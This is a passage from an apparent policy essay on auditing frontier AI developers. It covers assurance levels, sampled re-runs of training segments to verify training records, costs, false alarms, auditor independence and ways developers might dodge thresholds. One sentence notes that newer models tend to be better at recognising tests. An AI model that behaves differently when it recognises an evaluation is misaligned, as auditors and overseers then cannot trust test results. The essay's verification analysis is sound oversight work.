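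At AAL-2, the auditor spends months examining the whole company. It gets samples of logs, records of how the company allocates its computing, and interviews with staff in several departments. It repeats some of the company's own tests and checks that the tested model is the one in service. This can expose negligence and selective reporting. But the auditor assumes that its samples are representative and that nobody is actively deceiving it, so it could miss a secret training run.

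AAL-3 is an audit lasting several years, in which auditors can access the weights of all models and examine anything else. They monitor training runs as they happen, using compute records and cryptographic evidence such as proof of training. They could then conclude that no undisclosed run exceeded an agreed size, provided the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent.

AAL-4 is for cases such as an agreement between the United States and China, where each side has to expect deliberate deception. Several independent teams make unannounced visits, take some hardware apart to look for tampering, and offer rewards to whistleblowers. The teams could still miss sabotaged chips or an entirely new way of cheating.

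| Level | Duration | Estimated cost | Readiness, as forecast in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks | $300,000–600,000 | Possible now |
| AAL-2 | Months | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027, with large investments |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027, with large investments |

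Brundage and colleagues call the cost estimates very uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI because companies and auditors have already tried it and it provides better evidence than a company's own assessment. For the leading developers, they recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal, since auditors at that level rely less on the company's statements and examine the company's practices as well as a single system. They suggest that a leading developer could be defined as any company that produced a system within three months of the state of the art during the past year.

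They recommend the two lower levels partly because they consider AAL-3 very difficult at present and AAL-4 infeasible. They expect that society may need both of the higher levels as AI becomes more dangerous.

Proof of training first appears at AAL-3. At AAL-1, the auditor gets only the company's own statements about how it trained the model, and AAL-2 does not include re-running any training, so an audit at either recommended level would not show whether the training record is true. The levels also don't specify how many items an auditor should sample.

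### An illustrative schedule

The schedule below is illustrative and does not come from any law or paper. It combines the sampling formulas with three levels of checking for a $500 million training run of 100,000 segments. It assumes that the auditor picks segments at random, that every false segment fails when checked, and that the auditor and developer pay the same price for computing.

| Level | False segments to find | Detection probability | Segments to re-run | Share of the run | Cost of re-runs |
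|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 10% | 90% | 22 | 0.02% | $110,000 |
| Raised | 1% | 95% | 299 | 0.3% | $1.5 million |
| Highest | 0.1% | 99% | 4,603 | 4.6% | $23 million |

The basic level could apply to every developer required to seal its training records. The raised level could apply to models near the frontier or in critical sectors, and the highest to models that could help cause mass casualties or that fall under a treaty between rivals. Each step up requires about 14 or 15 times as many checks. Most of that increase comes from looking for violations a tenth the size, and the rest from the higher detection probability.

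Even the highest level would miss a single false segment 95% of the time, and ten false segments 62% of the time. Each level should therefore include the continuity rule, which only requires comparing hashes across the whole run. The quick tests that Choi and colleagues applied to every segment could find some other breaks. Those tests used 1.3% of training compute, which here would cost $6.5 million, more than four times as much as 299 re-runs. A regulator might therefore reserve them for the highest level.

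Storage costs the same at every level, because the developer has to seal its records before it knows which segments the auditor will choose. For a model with 405 billion weights, the hard drives for 100,000 full checkpoints would cost about €7 million, far more than the re-runs at the basic level. Saving a tenth as many checkpoints would cut the cost of the drives to about €0.7 million. The auditor's 22 segments would then be ten times as long and cost $1.1 million to re-run, but the total would still fall by about three quarters.

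More checks also mean more false alarms. If one honest segment in 1,000 fails, the chance of at least one false alarm is 2% at the basic level, 26% with 299 checks, and 99% at the highest level. Repeating the failed checks resolves mismatches caused by temporary faults in the auditor's machines, but not those caused by faults in the original training. If faults in the original training affect one segment in 10,000, an honest developer at the highest level has a 37% chance of at least one mismatch that repeated checks can't resolve, which would lead to an investigation.

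The other parts of the schedule could rise as follows:

| Level | Records opened | Wider access | Timing | After an unexplained failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Training segments and a sample of answers | AAL-1 | Once, after training | More segments checked |
| Raised | Also reinforcement learning logs and accounts of all computing | AAL-2 | After each major training run and before release | No release until resolved |
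| Highest | Also network traffic and memory at all known sites | AAL-3 or AAL-4 | During training | Training paused |

Even 22 re-runs require a computer to process the developer's weights and data, which AAL-1 access doesn't allow. The basic level would therefore need a sealed room or another protected method for the re-runs alone. An auditor who otherwise has very little access could have very deep access inside the room.

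### Checking often enough to intervene

Suppose a run lasts 100 days and produces 1,000 segments a day, one of which is false. At the highest level, the auditor could select each segment with a probability of 4.6% as soon as the developer seals it. The auditor would then have a 50% chance of selecting a false segment within 15 days, and a 99% chance by the end of the run. An audit after training would have the same overall chance of selecting one, but by then the forbidden model would exist. Because the probability is the same for every segment, past selections would not help the developer predict future ones.

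Other parts of an audit can happen less often. Brundage and colleagues suggest examining slow-changing matters, such as a company's safety culture, once or twice a year. Each new training run, release or serious incident would trigger its own review, and automated tools would monitor the deployed model's behaviour. Each certificate would state the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, and would lapse or drop to a lower level when they change.

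AMC Insights (2026) proposes a treaty inspectorate that constantly monitors electricity grids, chip exports and cloud computing. Inspectors would visit the most important sites routinely, and other sites after an anomaly or at a member state's request. Unusual computing activity would trigger an inspection automatically, because states have historically avoided demanding inspections of a violator with a powerful ally.

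### Who pays and who has the machines

At $2 per chip-hour, the $500 million run takes 250 million chip-hours. An auditor with 1,000 chips of the right type could re-run 22 segments in just over two days and 299 in a month. Re-running 4,603 segments would take 16 months, or one month with about 16,000 chips.

Brundage and colleagues say auditors should have enough computing power for re-runs, but they do not say who should own it. The developer already has suitable chips, but an auditor using them would need a way to prevent the developer from tampering with the results. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of ways to verify AI agreements includes an option in which data centres log their work and states re-run a fraction of it on hardware they all trust. Within one country, a regulator could buy its own chips. At the same hourly price, a cluster of 1,000 chips would cost about $17.5 million a year and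 could complete eleven audits at the raised level. The cluster would have to include several types of chips, because exact re-runs usually need the type the developer trained on.

Other industries divide auditing between public and private bodies. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared nine auditing systems, mostly in the United States. Public bodies did more of the work where information was sensitive, claims were expensive to verify, and failures were uncertain or could harm outsiders. In aviation, public bodies help design the audits, collect the evidence and judge it. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence under public supervision. For advanced AI, Stein and colleagues want public bodies directly involved in tests that require access to a model's internals. Private firms could do most of the auditing of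 governance and security, and most of the tests that use only a model's answers.

They recommend funding this with both public money and industry fees. The fee for a re-run could rise with the size of the training run, because larger runs cost more to repeat. Brundage and colleagues want auditors' payment not to depend on the result, but acknowledge that auditors may still fear losing future work if they displease a client. Other professions often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of an audit firm's income. An AI auditor whose only clients were the six companies in the White House agreement would get 17% of its income from each if they all paid the same. If the fees went into a common fund, and a regulator assigned auditors and paid them from it, auditors would depend much less on their clients.

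### Small firms and scarce auditors

Duties that rise with capability may still favour large companies, which can spread fixed costs over more revenue. A $450,000 AAL-1 audit adds 0.09% to the cost of a $500 million training run, but 4.5% to the cost of a $10 million run. Re-runs are less of a problem. If the smaller run also has 100,000 segments, re-running 22 of them costs only $2,200. Most of the burden on small firms would come from experts, secure rooms and record-keeping.

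Exempting small firms would remove this burden, but a small firm can also build a dangerous model. At the highest level, an audit costing several million dollars a year could add a third or more to the cost of a small firm's $10 million training run. Shared facilities and public funding would help, and they fit Hatta's wish for duties that developers can afford. Without them, the objection is sound, because a small competitor might have to sell to a larger one.

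There may also be too few auditors. Stein and colleagues estimate that a public body in a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the EU might need hundreds of employees, as regulators of nuclear safety and the life sciences do. Many people with the right skills own shares in AI companies. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit, but let other team members take part if they disclose theirs. They also suggest training academics to work as part-time auditors and combining large accounting firms with specialist groups. Auditors may refuse the riskiest clients for fear of lawsuits, so Brundage and colleagues want limited legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow accepted methods.

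Sampled re-runs need fewer experts than most other parts of an audit because machines do the computation and the comparison. People are needed mainly when results don't match. If one check in 1,000 fails even though the developer was honest, an audit at the raised level produces 0.3 false mismatches on average, and one at the highest level produces 4.6. Making training exactly repeatable would therefore save scarce staff time as well as reduce false accusations.

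### Staying just below a level

A developer whose model falls just short of the highest level avoids much closer scrutiny and more than $21 million in re-runs. To stay below that level, a developer might hold back a model's test scores or divide a project into smaller ones.

The number of checks could instead rise gradually. It grows about 15-fold between the raised and highest levels. If it increased by a factor of 1.3 with each tenth of that distance, a model slightly above the raised level would need about 390 checks, and a small change in its score would never save the developer much. This works only if equal steps on the capability scale mean roughly equal increases in danger, which existing indexes don't guarantee. Access is also harder to increase gradually, because the auditor is either allowed into the building or not.

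A regulator could also apply the higher level of checks to a random tenth of the runs just below a limit. As long as the developer saves checkpoints equally often at both levels, the auditor can choose these runs after training, and can return to an old run if the model turns out to be more capable than its first tests suggested. The best response to developers splitting a project into smaller runs is to audit the company as a whole, as Brundage and colleagues recommend, and to add up all of its training.

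### When the most capable models are the hardest to check

The highest level would apply to the models that auditors are least prepared to check. The re-run systems are still untested at frontier scale, and newer models tend to be better at recognising tests. These models' secrets are also more valuable, so a leak does more damage. An article in War on the Rocks argues that more assurance may expose strategically valuable information, while limiting that exposure leaves doubts that domestic opponents can use to demand still more assurance. In the illustrative schedule, the highest level opens about 200 times as many segments as the basic one, and each opening could lead to a leak.

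A regulator could respond by making permission to release a model or train a larger one depend on the checks. If no auditor can yet carry out the highest level of checks on a certain kind of model, the developer would have to wait. Developers would then have a strong reason to pay for better methods. Brundage and colleagues already want auditors to assume the worst about companies that refuse access without a good reason. But waiting would also penalise companies willing to cooperate, and governments may not accept the delay if a rival country continues development.

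In the meantime, an auditor could try the basic level on a real frontier run. Re-running 22 segments for $110,000 would cost less than the cheapest AAL-1 audit, though preparing the run and a secure room would cost far more. If all 22 matched, the auditor could be 95% confident only that fewer than 13% of segments would fail. Lowering that limit to 1% would take 299 matches with no failures. Any failures would help estimate how often honest segments fail at that scale, which nobody has published. An auditor needs that rate before it can set a tolerance or accuse anyone of cheating.
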